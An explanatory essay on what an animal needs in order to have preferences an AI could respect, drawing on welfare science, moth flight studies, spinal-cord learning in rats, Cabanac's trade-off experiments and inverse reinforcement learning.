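# Minimal conditions for an animal to have preferences an AI could respect

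## What a preference is, and what respecting one requires

A preference is a lasting ranking of one outcome above another that guides what an individual chooses. Other animals mostly can't describe their preferences as humans can, so since the 1970s animal welfare scientists have offered them choices, watched what they did, and argued about what the results mean. A hermit crab, for example, lives in an empty snail shell that it carries for protection from predators. If an experimenter sends a small electric shock into the shell and the crab climbs out, an AI meant to act on what the crab wants has to decide whether the crab wanted to leave.

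A crab that leaves its shell when shocked may be acting on reflex, as a leg kicks when a doctor taps the knee, or it may find the shock unpleasant enough to give up its shelter to escape it. Elwood (2025) argues in *Changing priorities about protective shelters* that the crab makes a decision, since crabs in a better kind of shell stay until the voltage is higher. He grants that this is consistent with pain but does not prove it.

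Anyone who designs a powerful AI to serve what others want must decide whose wants count. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), proposed in 2004, would have an AI do what humanity would agree on wanting after learning and reflecting more. CEV starts from human wants and leaves out animals' own, but some later proposals would include them. An AI built on those proposals would first have to know which creatures have wants.

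### Reflex and nociception

Humans experience one version of the crab problem themselves. When someone touches a hot stove, the arm jerks back, typically before the person has registered any pain. *Reflexes*, a textbook chapter from Indiana University, describes the circuit. Heat excites sensory neurons that run from the hand to the spinal cord, where the signal crosses two synapses to reach the motor neuron that contracts the biceps. Another branch of the circuit inhibits the motor neuron of the triceps, the muscle that had been extending the arm toward the stove, so that the triceps doesn't resist the withdrawal.

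When a person pulls a hand back from a burn, the pain arrives after the hand has begun to move, so it cannot have caused the movement. The withdrawal is therefore not evidence of pain, even though the person is in pain. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, applies this reasoning to animals: seeing an animal pull back from heat in the same way shows little more than that it has a withdrawal reflex.

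A reflex is a fixed response to a stimulus, produced without weighing alternatives. Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a bell because it had been paired with food, and the Indiana chapter classifies this as a learned reflex, so learning alone does not show that an animal weighs alternatives. By contrast, a cook carrying a hot dish to the table feels the heat through the cloth and wants to let go, but holds on because dropping the dish would ruin dinner. This is a motivational trade-off, a flexible choice that balances competing motives. It requires some kind of central evaluation, which is processing that brings needs, risks and opportunities together and weighs them against each other.

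The cook example also shows that the border is less clear in practice than in the definitions, because the brain can weaken or strengthen what the spinal cord does. Researchers once hoped that the strength of the withdrawal reflex could measure human pain, but *Experimental nerve block study on painful withdrawal reflex responses in humans* cites several later studies in which the relationship was not clear-cut.

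Nociception is the nervous system's detection of damaging or potentially damaging stimuli, and it need not involve any feeling. Under general anaesthesia, a patient's heart rate and blood pressure can rise in response to surgery, which UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* classes as nociception without pain. Pain can also occur without nociception. Some people are in pain after a stroke although nothing is damaging their tissue and no nociceptor is signalling damage.

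### Valence and sentience

The anaesthetised patient lacks valence, the felt goodness or badness of an experience. A stubbed toe has negative valence, and a warm bath usually has positive valence. Birch describes pain as having a sensory part, which places the injury somewhere on the body, and an affective part, which makes it feel bad. The two can occur separately. Some people with sepsis report an overwhelming sense that they are about to die. This feels extremely bad, but it has no particular location in the body, and the word "pain" hardly fits it. An animal might have feelings of this sort without having pain as humans know it.

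Sentience is the capacity for valenced experience, meaning experience that feels good or bad. Browning and Birch (2022), in *Animal sentience*, note that writers sometimes use the word for any subjective experience, but most debates on animal welfare concern the narrower sense. Sentience in this sense does not require intelligence or a concept of oneself, and it can be present when no one else can see it. Birch tells the story of Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 developed an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord and lay unresponsive for about five months. Her clinicians presumed that she was unconscious. Once she could use a keyboard, she reported that the suctioning of her airway had terrified her and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain. If doctors can miss sentience in another human for months, a crab's lack of visible expression is weak evidence that it is not sentient.

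### Choice and preference

A choice is an action, and a preference is whatever ranking lies behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as comparative and subjective, meaning that they compare one thing with another and belong to someone. A hen has a preference if she ranks litter above bare wire, but not if she merely likes litter.

Inferring a ranking from choices is difficult even with people. In the encyclopedia's example, a dinner guest named Erna is offered the last apple in the bowl or nothing, and politely takes nothing. Offered an apple, an orange or nothing, she takes the apple. Economists call a ranking inferred from choices alone a revealed preference. Under a simple rule for inferring one, X is at least as good as Y for an agent if the agent picks X from some set of options that also contains Y. Erna picked nothing when an apple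 was available, so nothing is at least as good as an apple. She picked an apple when nothing was available, so an apple is at least as good as nothing. By this rule she is indifferent between the two, but in fact she would like an apple and would also like not to take the last one. The experimenter's list of options left out a difference that mattered to her, and there is no reason to think the same mistake can't happen with hens and crabs.

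Some economists hold that a preference is nothing more than such a pattern of choice. Others, whom the encyclopedia calls mentalists, reply that preferences are states of mind, and that people have them about things they cannot choose between, such as which lottery ticket wins. A third group defines preferences by the role they play in weighing options and motivating action. If a pattern of choice is enough, machines and very simple animals can have preferences. If a state of mind is necessary, fewer animals and machines can have them, and if that state has to be felt, the number may be smaller still.

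The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Which animals realize which types of subjective welfare* distinguishes four things that are often confused: hedonic states, felt desires, belief-like preferences and choice-based preferences. A smoker can have all four at once. He enjoys the cigarette, craves the next one, judges that he would be better off quitting, and buys another packet. What he prefers depends on which of the four we mean. The evidence about animals usually concerns their choices, sometimes their desires, and seldom their judgements.

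### What respect asks for beyond avoiding harm

An AI could avoid harming hens by learning what injures them, but to respect their preferences it would have to find out which options they rank above others, and people are bad at guessing this. A British government committee concluded in 1965 that fine "chicken wire" was a poor floor for caged hens and recommended a heavier mesh. Fraser and Matthews (1997), in *Preference and Motivation Testing*, recount that when two researchers let hens choose between floors, the birds had no strong preference but on the whole leaned towards the wire the committee had condemned. Franks (2019), in *What do animals want?*, suggests that the study of animal motivation may need to re-examine its assumptions as it expands beyond its origins in efforts to relieve suffering on intensive farms.

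The first difficulty is identifying what an animal's preference is for. Early studies of whether pigs prefer straw to bare concrete gave inconsistent results, and later work showed why. Pigs want straw for foraging but hardly care about it while they eat or drink from a dispenser. For resting, they seek it out in the cold and avoid it in the heat, and sows want it much more just before they give birth. A pig therefore has several preferences about straw, tied to what it is doing. The shocked crab raises a related problem. If it chose to leave, it ranked open water above a shell with a current running through it. It presumably would have ranked an ordinary shell above both, but it wasn't offered one. An AI that concluded "this crab wants to be out of its shell" would correctly identify the crab's choice but mistake what it wanted.

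The strength of a preference matters because denying a weak one does the animal little harm. Fraser and Matthews contrast liking grapes more than cherries with wanting to live in a house rather than a dungeon. One way to measure strength is to compare a preference with hunger. Marian Dawkins, a biologist at Oxford, made hens choose between a cage with food and a cage with litter for dust-bathing after zero, three or twelve hours without food. Under those conditions, their wish to dust-bathe was about as strong as the appetite of a hen three hours without food. Another method is to make the animal work harder for each reward. When the number of plate presses needed for a reward rose from one to as many as thirty, pigs pressed more and kept their food intake fairly constant, but they did not do the same for the company of another pig.

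A further question is whether the ranking matters to the animal. A thermostat "prefers" twenty degrees to fifteen in the sense that it acts to bring twenty about, but opening a window doesn't wrong it. One natural answer is that a ranking matters to an animal when it feels bad not to get the higher-ranked option. Dawkins, however, defines welfare in *The Science of Animal Welfare* as health together with animals having what they want, and according to Browning and Birch, she has argued for a conception of welfare that doesn't involve sentience. This approach is attractive for an AI, which could measure what animals work to get. But it doesn't explain why an animal's wants would matter morally when a thermostat's "preference" doesn't. Most people who think an animal's wants have a moral claim on them seem to assume that the animal can feel disappointed, and it is hard to see what would replace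 that assumption.

Finally, animals sometimes choose what harms them. Hens go on using trap-nests, which let a bird in to lay and then hold her for hours without food or water until a handler comes. Fish swim away from copper in the water but generally fail to avoid phenol or selenium, even at lethal levels, presumably because they cannot detect them. When humans make harmful choices, philosophers appeal to "ideally considered" preferences, the ones a person would have after careful, calm and fully informed deliberation. According to the encyclopedia, there is no easy way to work out what these would be, even for humans, who can deliberate. Doing the same for a hen would mean extrapolating what she would want if she knew more, reasoned better or developed further.

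These difficulties yield four questions to put to any animal that appears to want something:

1. Is the behaviour more than reflex? It should change when the costs and benefits change, in a way that suggests weighing.
2. Is felt valence a realistic possibility? Proof is too much to ask for, and a bare logical possibility is too little.
3. Does the preference have a definite content and strength? An AI should be able to say what the animal ranks above what, under which conditions, and what the animal would give up for it.
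4. Could the preference be extrapolated? There has to be some fact about what this animal would want with better information, and some way of finding it out.

The answers can differ. The trap-nested hen ranks nests clearly enough, but it is unclear what she would think of the trap nest if she could reflect on it.

### Why no single experiment settles whether an animal feels

The second question is harder to answer because research on human consciousness relies heavily on people reporting what they experienced, and animals can do very little of that. Vision researchers at least have a good way to separate conscious from unconscious processing. They flash a second image right after the first, so that the viewer never consciously sees the first. Browning and Birch point out that there is no equivalent method for affect. There is also evidence that some human affect is unconscious, so even finding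 that an animal is in a negative emotional state would not establish that the state feels like anything.

Behaviour that would signal pain in a human is not enough to show that another organism feels pain. A paramecium, a single cell, backs away from strong salt solution and swims off in another direction. Hardly anyone believes that it suffers, and the obvious reason is that it has no nervous system. But saying which parts an animal needs in order to feel requires a theory of consciousness, and no theory is widely enough accepted to settle this.

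Researchers therefore look for markers, which are observable features that make sentience more likely without proving it. Birch compares them to symptoms of a disease. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?*, describe an injured dog that winces, limps, licks the wound, avoids the place where the injury happened and seeks out painkilling drugs. Each behaviour could have another explanation, but together they make pain very likely, and a sensible owner would act on that evidence.

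A marker can be evidence of sentience even for people who disagree about theory. Birch's condition is that it should raise the probability of sentience on at least one theory that a person takes seriously and lower it on none. To use invented numbers, someone might give a theory a 20 per cent chance of being right. On that theory, finding a certain kind of learning in an animal raises the probability that it is sentient from 30 to 80 per cent, while on every rival theory the probability stays at 30. If the finding doesn't change that person's confidence in the theories, the overall probability rises from 30 per cent to 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30, which is 40. This shift is modest, but several such findings can add up. Birch and his colleagues assess animals against eight criteria of this kind, and he uses the results to judge which animals are sentience candidates, beings whose sentience is a realistic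 enough possibility to call for precautions.

The choice of markers matters as much as the number. Birch's team gave no weight to the simplest conditioning, in which two stimuli overlap in time, because humans can learn such links from images they never consciously see. They gave some weight to trace conditioning, in which a gap separates the stimuli, because conscious awareness seems to help humans learn these links. An example is a tone followed a second later by a puff of air to the eye. Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, apply the same test more widely and reject as "red herrings" any measures also found where nothing is felt. Their comparison cases are plants and single-celled organisms, spinal cords cut off from the brain, mammals and birds without a working forebrain, and humans who are unaware. Between them, they approach and withdraw, show apparent emotion,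 tell stimuli apart, and respond differently when deprived of food or given painkillers.

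## Moths at a lamp and a rat's severed spinal cord: behaviour that only looks like preference

A moth circling a lamp and a rat's leg that stays up after shocks can both seem to show a preference, but the mechanisms behind these behaviours remove the reason to think they express a want. A moth often stays at a porch lamp when it could fly off into the dark garden, and it may circle until it crashes. If choices reveal preferences, the moth prefers the lamp, and seems to prefer it strongly. A rat's hind leg that receives a shock whenever it hangs down comes to stay up, even after a surgeon has cut the leg's connection to the brain.

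### Moths at a lamp

People have long proposed explanations for why moths fly to lamps. They may head for the light as they would for a gap in the leaves, or steer by the moon and mistake the lamp for it. The heat may attract them, or the glare may blind them. Testing these ideas requires three-dimensional tracks of small animals flying in near darkness, which almost nobody had until recently. Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024), in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, collected them in two ways. In Costa Rica they made 477 recordings of wild insects around lamps with a pair of synchronised high-speed cameras. In the laboratory they glued a tiny L-shaped frame with three reflective markers to the backs of moths and dragonflies, then released them in a tent two metres across with a single lamp inside. Infrared cameras tracked each insect's position and which way its back was facing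 over 538 flights.

The insects usually flew at right angles to the lamp, with their backs tilted towards it, and rarely flew straight at it. On a scale from −1 (back pointing straight away from the light) to 1 (straight at it), the four kinds of insect averaged between 0.79 and 0.84. Common darter dragonflies flying in darkness averaged 0.17. Yellow underwing moths normally bank at about 14 degrees, but their median bank angle near the lamp was 48 degrees.

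Most flying insects keep their backs to the brightest part of what they see, which biologists call the dorsal light response. For nearly all of the history of insect flight the brightest part has been the sky, even at night, so the response keeps an insect the right way up. An insect's wings push it forwards and towards its back, so when its back leans towards a lamp, it keeps turning towards the lamp and ends up circling it. An insect that passes over the lamp flips upside down and dives. One flying away from the lamp pitches up, slows and stalls.

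Fabian and colleagues tested this explanation against others. When they shone an ultraviolet lamp up at a white sheet overhead, so that it glowed like the sky, insects flew beneath it without clustering. When they spread the sheet on the ground and shone the lamp down on it, insects tumbled over and crashed. An insect that simply wanted light should have flown to the bright sheet both times. They also switched between two lamps while insects were circling. An insect that mistook the lamp for the moon should have kept the light on the same side of its body, but in 25 of 37 trials the insect reversed its direction around the new lamp. Finally, they simulated insects with and without the tilting response. Over five seconds, the simulated insects that tilted typically got no further from the lamp, while those that didn't tilt flew away from it at a median of 1.85 metres per second.

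The account has gaps. Three oleander hawkmoths ignored the lamps in the laboratory, although lamps in the field readily trap that species, and vinegar flies were also unaffected. Nobody knows why insects don't tilt towards the moon. The experiments also cover only the last few metres before the lamp. Fabian and colleagues knew of one study that had tracked moths from further away, in which 2 of 50 moths released 85 metres from a light ended their flight at it. That is evidence against strong long-range attraction, but it is only one study. In Imperial College London's *Flying insects become disorientated and trapped by artificial light*, Fabian describes what happens at 100 metres as a question for further research.

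An AI that inferred from moths' circling that they want light would keep lamps burning and perhaps put up more, trapping the animals it meant to please. The circling shows how a moth's body responds to a bright object, but not whether the moth prefers light to darkness. Moths may well have preferences about other things, such as food or mates, and Birch counts adult insects as sentience candidates. A lamp probably interferes with those preferences, so the AI would have some reason to shield it. But that reason depends on an assumption about what moths are trying to do, which their staying at the lamp doesn't support.

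### Learning in a severed spinal cord

Learning may not be enough to separate real preferences from behaviour that only looks like preference. An animal that learns to avoid what hurts it looks much more like it wants something than a moth does, since the moth's tilt is probably innate. But James Grau, a neuroscientist at Texas A&M University, has spent decades studying a case that counts against using learning as the test, the severed spinal cord of a rat.

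Grau, Barstow and Joynes (1998) reported the basic experiment in *Instrumental Learning Within the Spinal Cord*. The researchers cut a rat's spinal cord at chest height, so that no signals pass between the brain and the hind legs. After the rat recovers, they rest it in a tube with its hind legs hanging free. Whenever one leg extends, a wire taped to its paw touches a dish of salt water, which closes a circuit and shocks a muscle in the leg. The shock makes the leg flex, which ends the shock. Over half an hour, the leg stays up for longer and longer.

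Shocks alone might change how a leg moves, so each of these "master" rats has a "yoked" partner that receives the same shocks at the same moments, whatever its own leg is doing. The partner's leg jerks up each time, but the flexions don't get longer. The two rats' treatment differs only in whether the shocks each rat receives depend on the position of its own leg.

This comparison had misled people before. Researchers in the 1960s and 1970s made similar claims, and their critics pointed out that a pair of simple machines would produce the same difference with no learning at all. Imagine two mechanical legs that sag at varying speeds and jerk up when shocked. Whenever the master leg touches the water, a shock lifts it at once. When the yoked leg sags first, it sits in the water until the master leg happens to fall too. The master leg therefore spends less time in the water, though it has learned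 nothing. As Grau, Huie and colleagues (2012) explain in *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*, the answer was to measure how long each flexion lasts. For each minute of training they calculate:

average flexion = (60 seconds − time in the water) ÷ (number of flexions + 1)

If a leg spends 12 seconds of a minute in the water and flexes 23 times, its average flexion is the 48 seconds out of the water divided by one more than the number of flexions, which is 48 ÷ 24, or 2 seconds. If it later spends 4 seconds in the water and flexes 3 times, the average is 56 ÷ 4, or 14 seconds. The mechanical legs can't produce such a rise. If anything, the master machine should have shorter flexions than the yoked one, because it gets lifted more often.

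When the researchers later shocked every rat only when its leg extended, the former masters learned the response faster than rats new to the task. The former yoked rats failed to learn it, although they flexed their legs more often than any others and so repeatedly encountered the rule. Six minutes of shocks unrelated to the leg's position blocked learning for up to 48 hours. A spinal cord cut off from the brain can therefore produce something like "learned helplessness", the psychologists' term for a similar failure in whole animals, which people tend to explain as despair.

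Delaying the start of the shock by a tenth of a second abolished learning, but delaying its end by the same amount did not. If the cord were learning to escape the shock, the delay in relief should have mattered too. Grau and colleagues suggest instead that nerve signals about the leg's angle come to trigger flexion because they repeatedly coincide with the start of a shock. When the leg sags back towards the angle that brings a shock, those signals make it flex again. This is close to Pavlov's conditioning of dogs, with the leg's angle in place of the bell.

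Spinal cords can learn to associate one stimulus with another. Grau, Hudson and colleagues (2024), in *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function*, review experiments that paired a weak stimulus to one nerve in the leg with a strong stimulus to another. After enough pairings, the weak stimulus produced a stronger flexion than it did in animals that had received the two stimuli separately. The cord learned only when the weak stimulus came first, and the response faded when the weak stimulus was then presented alone. Cords that had already received the weak stimulus many times by itself learned less from the pairing, an effect that psychologists usually attribute to attention.

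Another group, led by Aya Takeoka, has since found some of the neurons involved. According to RIKEN's *brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought*, the group trained mouse spinal cords in ten minutes, and the effect lasted until the next day. Mice with one set of spinal neurons disabled could not learn the response. When the researchers silenced a different set the day after training, the cord no longer produced the learned response. The muscle also seems to store part of the response, because when Grau's group trained rats for half an hour and then removed the stretch of spinal cord that does the learning, the leg stayed up.

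Grau and colleagues write that the rats "perceive no pain" from these shocks, because the fibres that would carry the signals to the brain are cut. People with complete injuries at the same level of the spine likewise report no feeling below the waist. These reports can't rule out some separate feeling in the cord, since people can report only what reaches the part of them that produces reports. But the only evidence for such a feeling would be the learning itself, and the leg-angle account explains the learning without it. This is why Mason and Lavery include severed spinal cords among their comparison cases for tests of pain.

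The cord also lacks most of what a preference requires. With this shock, experimenters can train the leg to flex but not to extend, and they can't teach the same movement with a different reward or punishment. An intact rat can learn many ways to avoid a shock and choose among them. The cord has one response, which the shock already produced before training and which training prolongs. Even if a preference is only a pattern of behaviour, so that the cord could be said to prefer a raised leg, that preference gives an AI no reason to care whether the leg is up or down.

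Learning to avoid harm is therefore not sufficient for preference, though more demanding kinds of learning may still be evidence for it. The rat in the tube still has a working brain and may want many things, including to get out, but an AI could not learn about them from the leg's movements. It could learn that shocks the leg can't control make the spinal cord more sensitive to touch and less able to learn. That would matter to a patient with a partial injury, but it is evidence of damage rather than preference.

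### Why behaviour alone cannot settle what an animal wants

Observers made the same mistake in both cases. They explained the behaviour with a goal and an unstated assumption about how the animal acts on its goals. "The moth wants light" explains the circling only if moths are very clumsy at pursuing what they want.

Computer scientists have studied this problem in humans using inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for working out someone's goals from their behaviour. These methods represent the goals as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add a second unknown, the planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the agent's skill, bias and error. If π is the complete behaviour, R the reward function and p the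 planner, any pair of p and R for which p(R) = π explains the behaviour perfectly.

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour.

Suppose a moth has a lamp on its left and can tilt left, tilt right or fly level. It tilts left. In one explanation, tilting left scores 1, the other options score 0, and the moth picks the highest score. In another, tilting left scores −1, the others score 0, and the moth picks the lowest. In a third, all three score 0 and the moth tilts left regardless. All three explanations predict exactly what the moth does, and the same construction works for every other situation it could meet. Two more familiar explanations also fit, and an AI would act differently under each of the five.

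| What the moth wants | How it chooses | What an AI serving that want would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | By a fixed rule | Nothing on the moth's account |
| To do exactly what it does | Perfectly | Leave it alone, since it is already satisfied |
| To do anything else | As badly as possible | Stop it, whatever it is doing |
| To be near light | Clumsily | Keep the lamp on |
| To fly level | Well, but it takes the brightest direction for up | Shield the lamp |

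More observation would not remove these rivals, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI can already predict the behaviour perfectly. Fabian and colleagues' experiments were still worth doing, because they showed what insects do when the light comes from above, from below or from a new side. Those results make the fourth row look strained, but only if we assume that insects aren't trying to crash and that a response which evolved under open sky is misfiring. That assumption comes from evolutionary biology rather than the flight tracks, and even there Armstrong and Mindermann urge caution, because what evolution selects for is not the same as what an individual wants.

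Armstrong and Mindermann argue that when several explanations fit equally well, the usual rule of taking the simplest doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. Any explanation that fits has to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The explanations in the first three rows of the table add only a line or two to that program. A sensible account of a person also has to specify which of their actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are, which probably makes it longer. Every sensible account also has an opposite, with the rewards reversed and the planner reversed to match, that is almost exactly as simple.

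One objection is that this argument would also undermine physics. A physicist explains the history of the world by laws and starting conditions, and could write the whole history into either one, yet simplicity seems to serve physicists well enough. Similarly, if brains really do contain something like goals, a sensible account of a person might be long and still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. This is a fair criticism, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer their claim about sensible accounts as a conjecture with qualitative support. The reversed account is harder to rule out because it differs from the original by only a couple of minus signs, even though on that account the person wants the opposite. The choice between them doesn't matter for predicting behaviour, but an AI that means to act for someone has to commit to one reward function, and the wrong one can be disastrous.

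The first row is probably a correct account of the moth's tilt and the rat's leg, since both look like reflexes, though it is absurd as an account of a human being, because each of us knows that we want things. So with animals, an AI has to decide whether a piece of behaviour expresses any want at all, as well as what the animal wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals takes "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. People make these assumptions about each other all the time and often agree. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) argues that the result is neither a technicality nor a reason for total scepticism. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of preferences and biases would let an algorithm start to make sense of everything else humans have written on the subject. In his pessimistic one, preferences,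 beliefs and biases share so much machinery in the brain that a few examples can't separate them. Sammy Martin, a commenter on the essay, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of, since biases often affect the two differently. Neither approach helps much with moths, because they produce no writing and show no approval that we can detect.

Later work mostly states the assumptions explicitly and examines how wrong they can be. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much ambiguity remains under each of the most common models of behaviour, and how far real behaviour can depart from a model before the inferred goals are wrong. *More Than Irrational* (2025) shows that inference becomes practical if errors are assumed to come only from imperfect memory. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and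 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that these methods can accurately predict behaviour in new situations when their assumptions are roughly right, but that the assumptions are hard to verify. One study it covers traces professional tennis players' poor choices to mistaken beliefs, much as the last row of the table traces the moth's trouble to a mistake about which way is up.

Armstrong suggests that people interpret each other largely by empathy, projecting their own beliefs and preferences onto others. This works fairly well between humans because they are built alike, but it also leads people to think that a moth is attracted to the flame. Assumptions about an animal's preferences have to come from other sources, such as its anatomy, its evolutionary history, and experiments that test whether its behaviour changes when an outcome becomes more or less valuable to it.

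## Rats: the clearest case of a felt preference

A thirsty rat sits in a warm box and can reach a drink only by walking through a cold tunnel. It drinks less when the tunnel is colder and more when the drink is sweeter. Both effects are gradual, so temperature and sweetness together roughly predict how much the rat will drink. A spinal cord severed from the brain can't make this kind of trade-off, because it has one trained response and nothing to weigh it against.

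The case for rats is also stronger because they are mammals. Browning and Birch describe the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness, a 2012 statement by a group of scientists, as crystallising a consensus that all mammals and birds have brains complex enough to support conscious experience. Critics who deny that fish feel pain usually point out that fish lack a neocortex, the part of the brain most closely associated with conscious experience in humans, but rats have one. If any laboratory animal has felt preferences that an AI could identify, it is probably the rat, and the experiments on rats show what a full case would need to contain.

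### Paying for food and drink with cold

The physiologist Michel Cabanac wanted to know how animals settle conflicts between needs as different as warmth and food. *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) describes an early experiment, published in 1982, in which he and K. G. Johnson made rats cross a cold tunnel to eat. The rats ate larger meals less often. Each crossing exposed a rat to the same amount of cold however much it ate, so larger meals let it get the same food with less discomfort.

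Rats also adapt to other obstacles to eating. *Ambient temperature and food costs* describes rats that had to press a bar to start a meal and again to get each pellet. Changing the effort needed to start a meal changed how often they ate and how much they ate each time, but not how much they ate in total. In *Adaptive behaviour of laboratory rats feeding in hot conditions*, Johnson and Strack compared six rats that could eat only in strong heat with a similar group that ate at a comfortable temperature. The rats in the heat took shorter, more frequent meals and ate less overall. A likely reason for the different pattern is that rats using the cold tunnel face the cold on each trip, however long they then eat, whereas rats eating in a hot room are exposed to the heat for as long as they stay.

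Swiergiel and Cabanac (1988), in *Influence de la richesse énergétique de l'aliment sur le comportement alimentaire*, accustomed seven rats to feeding for two hours a day and made them go into −15 °C cold to get their food, in conditions as close to natural as they could manage. *Rats eating and hoarding as a function of body weight* describes a similar setup, in which a zigzag alley at −15 °C held food 1, 4 or 16 metres from a warm shelter. The rats ate the same amount over the two hours regardless of the distance or how much weight they had lost beforehand. But the further a rat was below its usual weight, the more food it carried back to the shelter to hoard. Like the pigs that pressed harder to keep their food intake constant, these rats treated their daily food almost as a necessity.

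Meal patterns are fairly weak evidence of weighing, because a simple mechanism could produce them. If cold merely keeps a rat at home until it is very hungry, it will eat rarely and then eat a lot, without ever weighing the cold against the food. Cabanac's later work with Marta Balasko, published in 1998, is harder to explain this way. They deprived rats of water and let them drink at the far end of a tunnel, varying the tunnel's temperature and the amount of saccharin in the liquid. The rats drank a little more with each increase in warmth or sweetness. From these results, Balasko and Cabanac fitted a surface that predicts how much a rat will drink at untested combinations of temperature and sweetness.

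Such a surface gives an exchange rate between warmth and sweetness. Write V(T, s) for the volume a rat drinks when the tunnel is at temperature T and the liquid has sweetness s. If two combinations give the same V, the rat is indifferent between them, at least by this measure. For small changes, the number of degrees that one extra unit of sweetness makes up for is:

exchange rate = (extra volume per unit of sweetness) ÷ (extra volume per degree)

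If, to use invented numbers, a rat drinks 0.2 millilitres more for each extra degree of warmth and 0.5 more for each extra unit of sweetness, then one unit of sweetness is worth 2.5 degrees. A rat facing a tunnel ten degrees colder would drink as much as before if the experimenter added four units of sweetness. Saccharin contains no usable energy, so the rats were accepting more cold for a taste with no food value.

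In much earlier experiments, by contrast, rats that had to bear electric shocks to eat stopped caring about food at a certain shock level, rather than giving it up gradually as the shocks grew stronger. A switch in which fear or pain turns feeding off could produce that pattern, but not a smooth surface, because at every point on such a surface the rat is still responding to both the cold and the sweetness.

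### The argument for a common currency

Cabanac drew a larger conclusion from his experiments. Physiologists could measure an animal's drive to eat or to keep warm, but they had no unit in which to compare the two, and he argued that the animal itself must have one. The theory in Cabanac (1992), in *Pleasure the common currency*, comes down to three premises:

1. An animal whose needs conflict has to rank them in order to act.
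2. To rank different needs, it has to measure them on a single scale.
3. That scale is pleasure, and the animal acts so as to get as much of it as possible.

On this view, the cold tunnel feels bad, the sweet drink feels good, and the rat keeps drinking as long as the experience feels good on balance. If the argument is sound, every motivational trade-off is evidence of feeling, because making the trade-off requires feeling.

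The first premise is hard to dispute for a rat that can't drink and stay warm at the same time, because its behaviour varies with what each option offers.

The second is less secure. Extra sweetness made up for extra cold in Balasko and Cabanac's rats, so they weren't following a fixed order of priority, such as "drink until no longer thirsty, then get warm", which requires no comparison of amounts. But a scale that describes an animal's behaviour may have no counterpart in its brain. Economists can assign numbers to any reasonably consistent set of choices, even those of a shopper who has never heard of utility. The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that brains may not compute economic values at all.

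There is some direct evidence for a scale. Electrical stimulation of certain parts of the brain rewards an animal without ever satisfying it, whereas food stops being rewarding once the animal is full. This suggests that the stimulated neurons carry a signal for reward in general rather than for any one need. *On the neural computation of utility* builds a model on such work. In the model, one channel in the brain registers what the goal is and where, another predicts when it will be available, and a third weights properties such as the concentration of a sugar solution or the temperature of a current of air according to the state of the body. A common scale would need this kind of weighting. Rats can also treat very different sensations as roughly equivalent. In *Characterization of cold sensitivity and thermal preference using an operant orofacial assay*, rats collected a reward while touching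 a surface with their faces, and could choose between a surface at −4 °C and one at 48 °C. They got about as much reward per contact at either temperature, and significantly less than at a comfortable 37 °C. The test may have been too coarse to pick up a small difference, but extreme cold and extreme heat seem to have deterred these rats about equally.

The argument depends most on the third premise, the only one that involves feeling. Cabanac's best evidence for it comes from people. In one study, volunteers rated a sweet solution as less pleasant after swallowing glucose syrup, so the pleasure of sweetness followed the body's need for sugar. In other studies, Cabanac and his colleagues created conflicts between motives such as fatigue, cold, pain and the wish to earn money or play a video game, and proposed that pleasure and displeasure determined which took priority. Experimenters can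 ask people to rate pleasure first, then check whether their choices follow the ratings.

This check isn't available with rats. Cabanac measures an animal's pleasure by its choices, so the claim that rats choose what gives them the most pleasure is true by definition. Evidence that a feeling lies behind the choice has to come from elsewhere.

The idea that brains compare options by how they feel also has rivals. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, notes a "striking variety" in what researchers have proposed as the single scale, including biological fitness. A brain that evolved to compare options by their likely effect on survival could use a single scale without feeling anything.

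One experiment separates motivation from pleasure. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and researchers use these facial reactions as a measure of enjoyment that doesn't depend on choice. *Hypothalamic Cooling Elicits Eating* reports that cooling the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that helps regulate hunger and temperature, made rats eat but didn't change their facial reactions to taste. The cooling had raised the value of eating without making the food taste better. Cabanac could reply that eating has pleasures other than taste, and that a rat with a cold hypothalamus might enjoy the warmth of a meal. That would save the premise, but only by assuming a pleasure nobody has measured.

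Brown and Birch conclude that trade-offs in rats provide some evidence of sentience but are far from conclusive on their own. Nobody seems to have established whether humans need conscious feeling to make trade-offs. The worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, also balances attraction against harm.

### When pain takes over

The philosopher Brown had earlier raised a different objection to Cabanac, that pain often makes weighing harder. On Cabanac's view, someone who stubs a toe on the way to an appointment can weigh the unpleasantness of running on it against the consequences of being late. But the pain may briefly drive the appointment out of mind, and thinking about anything else takes effort. Similarly, a patient deciding whether to have an operation would probably choose better if she knew about the problem from a scan than if it was hurting her while she thought.

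Experiments on people support this. Pain makes them worse at telling high tones from low ones, and at saying whether a letter on a screen matches the one shown two letters earlier. It also changes their choices. They give too much weight to stopping their present pain, even compared with pain they may feel later, and they take more risks and favour rewards that come sooner. Felt pain therefore seems a poor common scale for comparing options, because feeling it changes how much weight people give it.

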